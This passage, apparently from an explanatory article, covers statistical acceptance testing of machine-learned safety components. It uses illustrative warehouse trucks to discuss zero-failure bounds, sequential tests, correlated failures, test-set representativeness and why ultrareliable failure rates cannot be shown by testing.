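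*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for an acceptance test of reinforcement learning policies, which are control programs that learned by trial and error. The test assumes that the buyer can only observe what the program does. Each test episode is one simulated attempt at a task, and it counts as a failure if the program exceeds a safety limit or does not complete the task. To show a failure probability of at most 5% with 90% confidence, a buyer needs 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. With 100 failures, the buyer needs 2,275 episodes, which is an observed failure rate of 4.4%. These numbers are small only because the target is lax. Showing the trucks' rate of 10^-5 per encounter with the same confidence would take 230,000 encounters without a failure.

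GS and colleagues also suggest that testers start with few episodes and add more only while a pass still looks feasible. This would save work, but their table does not support it, for the same reason that the warehouse tester could not keep extending the test. A policy that fails in exactly 5% of episodes and is checked for a pass after 45, 77, 105 and 132 episodes will pass about 20% of the time, twice the permitted error.

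Simpler formulas based on the normal distribution are risky when failures are rare. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes criteria for when to stop testing an AI system, such as one that detects obstacles for driverless trains. One criterion sets the number of test cases at n ≥ (z/d)² · p̂, where p̂ is the observed failure rate, d is the permitted uncertainty and z depends on the confidence level. If the first few test cases all succeed, p̂ is zero and the formula requires no further tests. Wiesbrock intends the formula for large samples, where this is not a problem. GS and colleagues chose the exact bound because such approximations become unreliable when the failure probability is close to 0 or 1.

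### Good systems that fail the test

The confidence level limits only the chance of accepting a bad component. A zero-failure test also often rejects good ones. A speed function with half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 hours without an unsafe command, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four. The version with the two blind spots, at 0.97 × 10^-4 per hour, meets the target but would fail the test about 95% of the time.

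A good component is less likely to fail a test that permits more events, but the test takes more hours. All the tests in the table have 95% confidence.

| Permitted events | Test length for the trucks, hours (illustrative) | Chance of passing at half the target rate | Chance of passing at a tenth of the target rate | True rate that gives a 90% chance of passing, as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
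| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% | 11% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% | 18% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 46% | 99% | 23% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 77% | over 99.9% | 41% |
| 17 | 255,000 | 90% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Developers should therefore aim well below the target. A speed function whose true rate is half the target needs a test of 255,000 hours to have a 90% chance of passing. One whose true rate is a tenth of the target has a slightly better chance of passing a test of 47,400 hours. Making the component five times better during development saves more than 200,000 hours of testing, which is a year of work for the whole fleet. Developers do not know the true rate before the test, so they have to estimate the margin from their own trials, which are shorter than the test.

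In acceptance testing, the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad system, and the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good one. In an example in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999), a statistician sets both risks in advance, along with a mean lifetime that counts as good and one that counts as bad. A military handbook then gives the number of failures to observe. The system is rejected if the last of these failures comes before a set total running time. A test that waits for four failures therefore permits three within that time.

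Wiesbrock gives a formula for planning such a test when the true failure probability p is expected to be about half the target p₀:

n ≥ (z₁ · √(p(1 − p)) + z₂ · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here z₁ depends on the risk of rejecting the good component and z₂ on the risk of accepting a bad one. For a 10% risk z is 1.28, and for a 5% risk it is 1.64. For the trucks' rate of 10^-5 per encounter, the formula gives 2.6 million encounters, or 260,000 hours, which is close to the 255,000 hours in the table. The normal approximation works because the expected number of failures in a test this long is a dozen or more.

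Large samples are easier to obtain when the test cases are images. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) considers a component that looks for stop signs in camera images. The component may miss a sign without giving a warning in at most 0.002 of the images that contain one, and the required confidence is 0.9999. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. A component with exactly the maximum rate would miss 200 on average.

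Under the zero-failure rule, about 4,600 images without a miss would support the same claim at the same confidence. But a detector that misses one sign in 1,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 1% chance of processing 4,600 images without a miss. In 100,000 images it would miss about 100 signs, give or take 10, and would almost certainly pass, so the larger test is worth the effort for such a detector.

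### Stopping early

A fixed-length test wastes time when the result is clear early. In a sequential test, the tester may check the results at any time and stop as soon as they are clear enough, because the stopping rules allow for repeated checks. The standards organisation ASTM includes such tests in E2696-21, its standard for testing product lifetimes, along with ways to calculate the average time to reach a decision.

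The classic method compares how well a bad rate and a good rate explain the results so far. For the trucks, let the bad rate be the target of 10^-4 per hour and the good rate a tenth of it. After k unsafe commands in t hours, the likelihood ratio is

L = 10^k · e^(-0.00009 t).

L falls steadily while there are no unsafe commands and rises tenfold with each one. The tester accepts the speed function when L drops to 1/20 and rejects it when L reaches 10. If the true rate is at the target or worse, the probability that L ever drops to 1/20 before a rejection is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks, so the test has 95% confidence.

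In this illustrative example, the tester accepts the function after 33,300 hours without an unsafe command, and each unsafe command adds 25,600 hours to the required time. The tester rejects the function if a second unsafe command occurs within the first 25,600 hours or a third within the first 51,200. A function that issues unsafe commands at a tenth of the target rate passes about 96% of the time, after 41,000 hours on average. A fixed-length test would have to allow two unsafe commands and last 63,000 hours to give that function a similar chance of passing.

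The drawback is that a run with no unsafe commands has to last 33,300 hours instead of 30,000. The total length is also unpredictable. A function that meets the required rate but happens to issue two unsafe commands would need 84,500 hours, which could delay an opening the operator has already announced.

### Repairs restart the count

After an unsafe command, the developers will want to find the cause and retrain the model. If they do, the test hours already completed were run on the previous version. Ladkin and Littlewood list a constant probability of failure among the conditions for the calculation, and retraining is meant to change that probability. It may also raise the probability, because retraining a learned component to fix one situation can alter its outputs in others.

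*Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, gives an example of a prototype whose failure rate fell during testing. The prototype failed ten times in 1,500 hours, and engineers found and corrected the cause of each failure. Four of the failures came in the first 175 hours, but only two in the last 700. The overall rate of one failure per 150 hours is therefore too high for the final version and far too low for the first. NIST fits a model in which the failure rate falls over time. Such a model describes the trend well, but using it to claim a rate for the latest version assumes that the latest repair worked as well as the earlier ones.

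If the developers may restart the count as often as they like, they can eventually obtain a clean test record for a component that is no better than the one they started with. Suppose the speed function produces unsafe commands at exactly its target rate and none of the repairs makes any difference. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of reaching 30,000 hours without an unsafe command. On average, the first such run will be complete after a total of 190,000 hours of testing, which the fleet of 50 trucks would reach in less than a year (illustrative figures).

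The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including failed ones. The developers can also agree on a maximum number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted 5% error among them. With five attempts, each has to meet 99% confidence, which takes 46,000 hours without an unsafe command. Whether test hours from earlier versions can count at all depends on how much an assessor may assume about a component before its test.

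### Why a Hoeffding bound asks for more

Some published test plans require far more data than the exact binomial calculation. For the system that warns taxiing pilots of No Entry signs, Pai calculates that developers need 26,393 independent images. The tolerance ε is 0.012, half of the gap between the maximum miss rate of 0.124 and the required 0.1, and Pai allows a probability δ of 0.001 that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than ε. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

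n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) = 7.60 / 0.000288 = 26,393 after rounding up.

The formula does not contain the miss rate because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution with a fixed range, including the worst case. For a yes-or-no result, the worst case is a failure probability of one half, where the variance, a measure of how much the results scatter, is highest at 0.25. At a miss rate of 0.1, the variance is only 0.09. The inequality also overstates how often large deviations occur. A normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, accounts for both points and needs about 6,800 images. An exact binomial calculation would give a similar number.

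A factor of four is tolerable, but the factor grows as failures become rarer. For the trucks' maximum rate of 10^-5 per encounter, the exact calculation requires 300,000 encounters without an unsafe command. Hoeffding's inequality would require 15 billion for the same claim, 50,000 times as many. This makes it unsuitable for rare hazardous outputs, although a developer who uses it by mistake will test more than necessary, not less.

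The inequality is useful for quantities that are not simply yes or no, such as the distance at which a truck stops. GS and colleagues use it to put a lower limit on a policy's average reward, the score it collects in an episode. But the limit can be useless if the range of possible scores is wide. In one of their simulations, the average reward over 10,000 episodes was 21.7, and the lower limit was −278. The calculation allowed for a range of about 20,000 points, nearly all of it irrelevant to how the policy behaved.

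### Several indicators at once

A safety case for the trucks would contain several SPIs, such as one for unsafe commands towards people and one for sudden stops that throw pallets off the forks. One test can cover them all, because every hour counts towards every indicator. The strictest target determines how long the test takes. If unsafe commands towards people may occur at most 10^-5 times per hour, the test takes 300,000 hours at 95% confidence, which is longer than the less strict indicators need (illustrative figures).

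The effect of testing several indicators on overall confidence depends on how the operator uses the results. If the operator will use the trucks only when every indicator passes, a system that misses one of its targets has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, because it must pass the test for that target. Adding indicators does not increase that risk, but it makes good systems less likely to pass. For example, if ten indicators are each at a tenth of their target rate, each has a 74% chance of passing its own zero-failure test. If the indicators are independent, the chance that all ten pass is 0.74^10, or about 5%.

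The situation is different if the operator treats each passed test as a separate result, for example by allowing the trucks only into the warehouse areas where they passed. If the trucks are exactly at the target rate in all ten areas, the chance that at least one area passes by luck is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With ten claims, each needs 99.5% confidence, and the multiplier for a test without failures rises from 3.0 to 5.3. The trucks then need 53,000 test hours in each area instead of 30,000 (illustrative figures).

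GS and colleagues apply this correction because they test each policy under many kinds of disturbance to identify the conditions in which it is reliable enough. One policy, which steers a simulated car, failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes without any disturbance. For 90% confidence across all nine test conditions together, the upper bound on its failure probability is 5.10%, just above the limit of 5%, so the policy was rejected. In a series with 15 conditions, the bound for the same 460 failures is 5.14%. Without the correction, it would be about 4.9%, and the policy would have passed. A buyer who planned to use the car only in undisturbed conditions could defend the uncorrected figure if they had decided this before seeing the results.

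A pass or fail this close to the limit means little in any case. In twelve tests with and without delays in the controls, the same car's failure rate ranged only from 4.0% to 4.9%. The car passed seven tests, including all three with the longest delay, and failed five, including all three without a delay.

Separate indicators for different groups of people require more testing, because only some of the test hours count towards each. Wiesbrock gives the example of a train that detects people with dark skin less reliably than people with light skin, and concludes that developers must demonstrate that the limit is met for each group, with test cases that represent that group. In the warehouse, suppose that one encounter in twenty takes place at the loading door. To show with 95% confidence that the rate there is at most 10^-5 per encounter, the trucks need 300,000 encounters at the door without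 an unsafe command. Collecting these in normal operation would take 600,000 hours, or three years for the whole fleet (all figures are illustrative).

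## What must be true of the tests for the result to hold?

Suppose the warehouse trucks' speed function has completed 30,000 hours without an unsafe command. The zero-failure rule then gives 95% confidence that it meets its illustrative target of 10^-4 per hour, provided that four conditions held during the test. The inputs must have the same distribution as those in use, each trial must be independent of earlier ones, the probability of failure must stay constant, and somebody must notice every failure. Retraining changes the probability of failure, which is why a repair restarts the count. The other three conditions can be violated even when the test record shows no failures. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their guidance after assessors told them that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and read off a safety integrity level. They think this generally won't work,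 because the conditions did not hold during that operation.

### Test inputs must match real use

Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the customer's inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in the supplier's records of past operation, and that a similar distribution is not enough. Some critical software, for example, has a maintenance mode that gives technicians access to its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches it on, and in this mode the software routinely fails at its critical function. In their example, the supplier knows the combination but the customer does not. The supplier's records leave out the maintenance sessions because nobody considers them part of normal use. If the customer's machine occasionally produces that combination, the software fails each time, even though the customer's inputs match the recorded ones in every other respect.

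No real test could meet that standard exactly, but the definition of failure probability as a sum over inputs shows that leaving out a situation can cause a far larger error than getting its proportion somewhat wrong. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is of a kind that never occurred in the test, such as a person on a kick scooter. If the trucks fail in all of these encounters, the failures add 10^-4 to the failure probability, which is ten times the illustrative target of 10^-5 per encounter. Now suppose instead that every kind of encounter occurred in the test, and that none is more than twice as common in use as in the test. The failure probability in use is then at most twice that in the test, as long as the encounters within each kind are alike.

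A fast test can easily miss some operating conditions. The fleet of 50 trucks would complete 30,000 hours in eight weeks, but if those weeks fell in summer, the test would not include low winter sun at the loading door. Seven or eight trucks running for a year would log the same hours and cover every season (illustrative figures).

Sometimes nobody knows that a condition matters. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had deliberately avoided dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors of this. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Such hidden factors are even harder to rule out for a learned component, because its developers cannot list what its outputs depend on. The outputs might depend on the flicker of the lamps or the shine of a freshly polished floor.

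Wrong proportions can also mislead by a lot, even when the testers count correctly. In an example from Wiesbrock, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the accuracy would be 90.7%.

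Either tester could have obtained 90.7% by weighting the results for each animal by how common it is. Wiesbrock warns that this changes the statistical significance. The first tester's estimate for dogs is based on only 100 pictures but makes up 43% of the weighted figure. After weighting, the 1,000 pictures give about the same precision as 335 pictures in the right proportions.

### Drawing tests from a model of the ODD

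To get the proportions right from the start, Wiesbrock proposes a probabilistic model of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system must operate. The modeller lists everything that can occur there, such as types of track, signals, weather and people, and divides each feature into classes, such as gentle and tight curves. Every possible situation then belongs to exactly one combination of classes, and the modeller gives each combination a probability. For example, if three in seven animals are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the probability that an animal is a black dog is 1/7. The tester draws combinations at random according to these probabilities and turns each into a concrete test, for instance by picking an exact radius for a tight curve.

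This differs from combinatorial testing, a common method in which testers cover many combinations of features with few tests. That method is good at finding faults, but it gives rare and common combinations similar weight, so its pass rate is weak evidence of the failure rate in use.

Specifying every probability is difficult because features depend on each other, so a complete table would need a separate entry for every combination of the features that influence a given one. Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the overall frequency of each class and a simple function for each dependency, such as how temperature shifts with the season, and an algorithm computes the remaining probabilities.

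Dependencies between features affect how often the tests include dangerous situations. Suppose 5% of the trucks' encounters take place at the loading door and 2% involve low sun, all of them at the door. A model that treats the two features as independent would produce low sun at the door in 0.1% of tests instead of 2%, so one of the most dangerous situations would appear a twentieth as often as it should.

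Wiesbrock says the modeller should keep dividing the features until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples within a class. He concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically, but argues that any approximation of the real population is better than none. He reports that even rough models did better than combinatorial testing in experiments. This argument is convincing for a classifier with an accuracy of about 90%, but less so for a target of 10^-5 per encounter, because the failures may be concentrated in a situation so rare that the modeller never thought of it.

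### Can an image dataset ever be large enough?

In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue that for most vision tasks no test set will ever be large enough to establish a failure rate. They criticize the usual way of building test sets, in which the makers choose classes, such as red cars on sunny days, and fill each class with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Statisticians call this quota sampling. The pictures within each class are not chosen at random, and a picture that nobody put online has no chance of being selected.

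The argument uses a formula for the error of such a sample:

mean squared error = E[ρ²] · (N − 1)/n · (1 − n/N) · σ².

Here N is the number of possible images, n is the number in the test, and σ² is the variance of the model's results, which is at most 1/4 when each result is right or wrong. ρ is the correlation between an image being in the test and the model getting it right. Suppose there are 10^20 possible images and testers somehow had half of them, or 5 × 10^19. If ρ were 0.1, which social scientists consider small, the typical error would be 5 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of 100 images. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of 10. Testers cannot calculate ρ from their sample, because that would require the model's results on all the other images.

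Their conclusion that testers need at least half of all images to get within 5 points does not follow, because a small sample cannot have a correlation of 0.1. By an inequality they quote, the average of the squared correlation, ρ², is at most n/(N − n), so for a million images out of 10^20, ρ is typically no more than 10^-7. A correlation that small can still make the result worthless, so they are right that the size of a dataset does not guarantee accuracy. But a modest dataset can also be accurate if its makers chose the images well, though nobody can tell from the dataset alone whether they did.

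If the sample is random, the number of possible images hardly matters. Goldman and Tsotsos accept this, and give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital, though using it for other hospitals requires another assumption. Similarly, if the warehouse trucks record every encounter during normal work, nobody chooses the images, and the encounters come directly from the operational profile.

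Weighting can also help if the failure rate is about the same within each group of images and reliable figures show how common each group is. Goldman and Tsotsos object that nobody has a census of images. The objection is strong for public roads, but a warehouse operator can count encounters. They recommend assessing how a model reaches its decisions, which could expose a model that recognises ships by the water around them but would not produce a rate to compare with a target.

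Burton (2022) argues in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* that nobody can perfectly characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate is always an approximation. Burton still wants test inputs to reflect the expected distribution, but expects that the measured rate will typically need support from other kinds of evidence.

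### Trials must be independent

Perception errors come in runs, so consecutive images of the same person add little information. *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?* (2026), a paper on detecting violence in video, uses the term "pseudo-replication" for treating thousands of such frames as independent observations.

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For n groups of m images each, it is

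n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · r),

where r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between groups rather than within them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the same formula for repeated runs of AI coding tasks. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which audits a benchmark for recognising the intent of drones, 176 sequences come from only 22 flight programs, with eight versions of each. The correlation is 0.68 for one measured quantity and 0.83 for another, so the 176 sequences are worth about 31 and 26 independent ones.

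Suppose, for illustration, that a test set for the trucks has a million images from 20,000 encounters, 50 from each, and r is 0.8. The effective size is about 24,900. Saving ten times as many images from the same encounters would raise it only to 25,000. If the function made no errors, a tester who counted images would claim at most 3 errors per million images with 95% confidence, but the limit based on the effective size is about 120 per million. Even the higher limit is optimistic, because the tester cannot estimate r from a test without errors, so it is safer to count encounters.

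When the images form one continuous stream, there are no natural groups. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) approximates k such images as equivalent to k / (2τ) independent ones, where τ is the number of images over which the correlation fades. For illustration, if the correlation fades over three seconds, or 30 images, the 36,000 images from an hour of driving are equivalent to about 600 independent ones.

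Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested a detector that finds cars in laser-scanner data and rejects detections when its uncertainty is above a threshold. The target limits the average share of wrong detections among those the detector accepts. To show that this share is at most 1%, they need at least 299 independent units without a wrong detection to choose the threshold, and another 368 to test it. The validation part of nuScenes, a standard dataset, has 6,019 frames, but they come from only 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. When Patel and Jung counted frames as independent, they could reach a verdict in 168 of 240 cases. When they counted recordings instead, they could reach one in only 5, none of which concerned the 1% limit. Even recordings may not be fully independent, since some come from the same vehicle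 on the same day.

The unit to count depends on the claim. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. These count as 30 independent units for a claim about new people. By the same reasoning, 30,000 hours in one warehouse may support a claim about that warehouse, but they are only one sample for a claim about warehouses in general.

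Counting encounters does not remove all dependence, because failures can also cluster across encounters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several causes. A vehicle may enter conditions in which it makes one mistake after another, or a first failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make further failures more likely. In a companion paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such clusters with two numbers, the probability p that a demand ends in failure and the probability q that a failure follows a failure. The chance of no failure in n demands is

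(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − q) · p / (1 − p))^(n − 1).

If q equals p, the demands are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. The table applies the formula to trucks that fail in exactly 10^-5 of encounters, the highest rate their target allows.

| Chance that a failure follows a failure (illustrative) | Average run of failures | Chance of passing a test of 300,000 encounters | Encounters needed for 95% confidence |
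|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-5 (independent) | 1 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 22% | 600,000 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 3 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 97% | 30 million |

The trucks cause the same number of failures in each row, but the failures come in fewer, longer runs with longer gaps between them. A smeared lens left uncleaned for an hour would affect about ten consecutive encounters. Counting the run as one event would restore independence, but it would hide that each of the ten encounters could have injured somebody.

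Independence is a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to their starting state in between. Ladkin and Littlewood give some nuclear protection systems as an example. They also allow software to retain information from earlier inputs, as long as the tester treats the whole sequence from one reset to the next as a single input. The trucks' function could then track a person over several images, provided none of the retained information affects the next encounter. Even a restart does not always guarantee this, because part of the Linux kernel's memory keeps its old contents at startup for the random number generator to use.

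### Somebody must notice every hazardous output

The zero-failure rule is about events that happened, whereas a test report contains only events that somebody recorded. Suppose reviewers go through the trucks' recordings and notice each unsafe command with probability d. If the true rate is λ, the recorded events occur at a rate of dλ, and the chance of recording none in t hours is e^(-dλt). With 95% confidence, the true rate is therefore at most

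3 / (d · t).

As an illustration, suppose a test runs for 30,000 hours without a recorded event. If the reviewers notice every hazardous event, this supports a bound of 3 / 30,000, or 10^-4 per hour, which meets the target. If they miss half the events, the fraction detected, d, is 0.5 and the bound is 3 / 15,000, or 2 × 10^-4 per hour, twice the target. The test would then have to run for 60,000 hours without a recorded event to meet the target.

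To estimate d, the tester can insert known unsafe commands into the recordings and see how many the reviewers find. Suppose, for illustration, that they find 10 out of 20. The reviewers' true detection rate could then be as low as 30% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound to 3.3 × 10^-4. The combined claim has only 90% confidence, because either estimate can be wrong. Goldman and Tsotsos object that a similar method, planting errors in a program, requires the planted errors to be as hard to find as the real ones.

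The calculation also assumes that the reviewers miss events at random. If they watch the same camera images that the speed function used, glare may hide a person from both. The reviewers then miss every event of that kind, and no amount of testing can establish an upper limit on how often such events happen. A separate sensor, such as a laser scanner mounted on the wall, would be a better reference.

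Other failures can mask a hazardous output, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that testers must find these cases too. If a truck has stalled because of a flat battery, an unsafe command has no visible effect. A runtime monitor or an alert driver can also mask an unsafe command. The test should therefore log the commands as well as the truck's movements.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that there be no false positives. These are less dangerous than missed events because they make a component look worse than it is, but when real failures are rare, false positives can far outnumber them. If reviewers wrongly flag one encounter in 1,000, a test of 300,000 encounters produces about 300 false alarms, while trucks failing at exactly the target rate would cause 3 real failures (illustrative figures). Someone has to recheck every flagged event, and it should not be a developer who wants to pass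 the test.

Published labels are not a perfect reference either. In Patel and Jung's study, a detection counts as wrong if it matches no car in the labels. One threshold let through 1,536 such detections that lay inside the camera image and hardly overlapped with any labelled object, and some of these may have been real cars that annotators missed. *Look Inside Each Video* (2026) notes that when two well-known video datasets, UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, were repeatedly relabelled, annotators disagreed substantially about what happened. The definition of an unsafe command in the warehouse is less open to interpretation, because it depends on distance and speed, which testers can measure.

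### One rate must not hide bad conditions

Wiesbrock gives numbers for the example of the train that detects people with dark skin less reliably. The system is allowed to miss at most one person in 10^8. It misses light-skinned people with a probability of 10^-10 and dark-skinned people with a probability of 2 × 10^-8. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly 10^-8, although the system is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person as a light-skinned one.

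Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation. Engineers first choose features of the ODD that are likely to affect performance, such as weather and time of day. Each combination, such as rain at night, is a situation, and the method assumes that the failure probability within it is roughly constant. After a successes and b failures in a situation, the estimated probability of success is

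(a + 1) / (a + b + 2),

and a separate uncertainty score is 2 / (a + b + 2). With no data, the estimate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. Both formulas come from Subjective Logic, a form of probability calculus that states uncertainty explicitly. If it is unclear which situation applied, the method divides the result between the candidates. For example, a failure that occurred in rain with a probability of 80% adds 0.8 failures to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. To obtain an overall figure, the method weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs.

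Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector they had trained on BDD100K, a large set of road images labelled with weather and time of day. They counted each labelled person in the 10,000 validation images as one trial, which the detector either passed or failed.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated probability of finding a person | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
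| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure is almost the same as the one for clear days, so the poor result in fog can't be seen from it. The 22 people in fog are less than 0.1% of the total, and the detector could have missed all of them without noticeably changing the average. With only 22 cases, the exact binomial method gives a wide 95% confidence interval for the detection rate in fog, about 8% to 45%. This is enough to conclude that the detector is worse in fog than on a clear day, but not how much worse. The interval should be wider still if several of the 22 people appeared in the same image.

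Small counts also make the estimate sensitive to wrong weather labels. Herd and colleagues deliberately relabelled some clear-day results as fog, and even a small share visibly improved the estimate for fog. By their formula, mislabelling 22 of the 4,242 clear-day cases as foggy would raise the estimate from 25% to about 44%. They report that realistic amounts of mislabelling did not change the ranking of the situations.

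Patel and Jung found that a standard quality measure can fail to reveal such a change. They chose an uncertainty threshold in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong detections below 10%. The share was 9% in the clear-weather test frames and 17% in rain, though the size of this increase is uncertain because the rain frames came from only 24 recordings. The quality measure, which scores how well the detector's uncertainty separates right from wrong detections, improved slightly in rain, from 0.844 to 0.856.

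Separate estimates also offer some protection against a wrong operational profile. A component that meets its target in every situation also meets it under any mix of those situations, provided the cases within each situation are like those in the test. Patel and Jung make this point for weather. A warehouse operator who had shown separately that the component meets its target in low sun could move the deliveries to late afternoon without invalidating the test.

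Testing each situation separately takes a lot of data. Ten features with two values each produce 1,024 situations, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that many of them would have hardly any data in a realistic ODD. The whole fleet of trucks would need three years to demonstrate the target separately for the loading door, and 15 years for a situation that makes up 1% of encounters. If only the overall rate matters, the requirement for such a rare situation can be less strict. A failure probability of 10^-4 in the 1% situation would use up a tenth of the overall target, and the fleet could demonstrate it in a year and a half (all figures illustrative).

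## What can be done when the required rate is too low to test?

Running the 50 warehouse trucks for eight weeks could demonstrate a rate of 10^-4 unsafe commands per hour, but demonstrating 10^-6 would take 15 years (illustrative figures). Aircraft makers face far stricter limits. In 1993, two papers argued that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets those limits.

### A million years of testing

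In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight system with a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, it fails once in 10^10 hours on average. Running n copies at once divides the average wait for the first failure by n.

| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure | Time without failure for 95% confidence |
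|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 3.4 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 342,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 34,200 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 342 years |

The middle column comes from Butler and Finelli, who warn that a verdict based on a single failure would be very unreliable. The last column follows from the zero-failure rule. A test with 10,000 copies would take more than 300 years.

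Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10^-7 per hour ultrareliable and those between 10^-7 and 10^-3 moderate. Their argument concerns the ultrareliable range. A target of 10^-6 for the trucks would be in the moderate range, where testing is very expensive but possible. A fleet of 750 trucks could complete the 3 million hours in a year.

The other paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), reaches the same conclusion by a different route. Suppose somebody has no opinion about a system beforehand, in the sense that every failure rate seems equally plausible, and then sees it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without one is

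t / (t + s).

For s = t this is one half. After 30,000 hours without an unsafe command, the trucks' speed function would have an even chance of completing another 30,000, but only a 3% chance of completing another million. Someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but tests for only 1,000 must start with confidence equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing. Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as a good development process, experience with similar products and formal proofs, but found none of it strong enough to justify that much confidence.

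### Extrapolating from repaired bugs

Reliability growth models seem to avoid the need for a long test by estimating the latest version's failure rate from the trend over earlier repairs. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs one at a time from six programs.

One of the programs failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 0.26% after the third and 0.077% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates. On this line, each repair divides the failure probability by about four. If the system processes ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10^-9 per mission corresponds to 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. The line reaches that level after 23 repairs.

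However, developers cannot repair a bug until it has caused a failure. According to the model, the 23rd bug causes one failure in about 10^14 inputs, and waiting for that failure would take 340,000 years. For the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model therefore shortens the test by a factor of 25 at best.

Even these figures assume that the line continues for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement. The line already underestimates the failure probability by a factor of three at the sixth repair, giving 0.026% instead of the measured 0.077%. A learned component is even less likely to follow such a line, because retraining can also make the component worse.

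### Slow systems that are quick to test

Butler and Finelli found one exception. The average wait for a failure is

test time per input × inputs per mission / permitted failure probability per mission.

A system is therefore much easier to check if it receives few inputs in operation but can process them quickly in a test. The table assumes a tenth of a second per test and the same limit of 10^-9 per ten-hour mission.

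| Inputs in operation | Average wait for a failure in testing |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli consider the table optimistic. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct. The exception is useful mainly for functions such as an emergency shutdown, which may have to act less than once a year.

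Staging encounters could speed up testing of the trucks a little. They meet a person or an obstacle every six minutes in normal use, and a staged encounter might take 30 seconds, so the test would run 12 times as fast. For a target of 10^-6 per hour, the fleet would then need 15 months instead of 15 years. But the trucks could do nothing else in that time, and somebody would have to stage 30 million encounters with the same mix of situations as in real use (all figures illustrative).

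### What driverless cars have logged

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Demonstrating a death rate 20% below the human one would take 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet.

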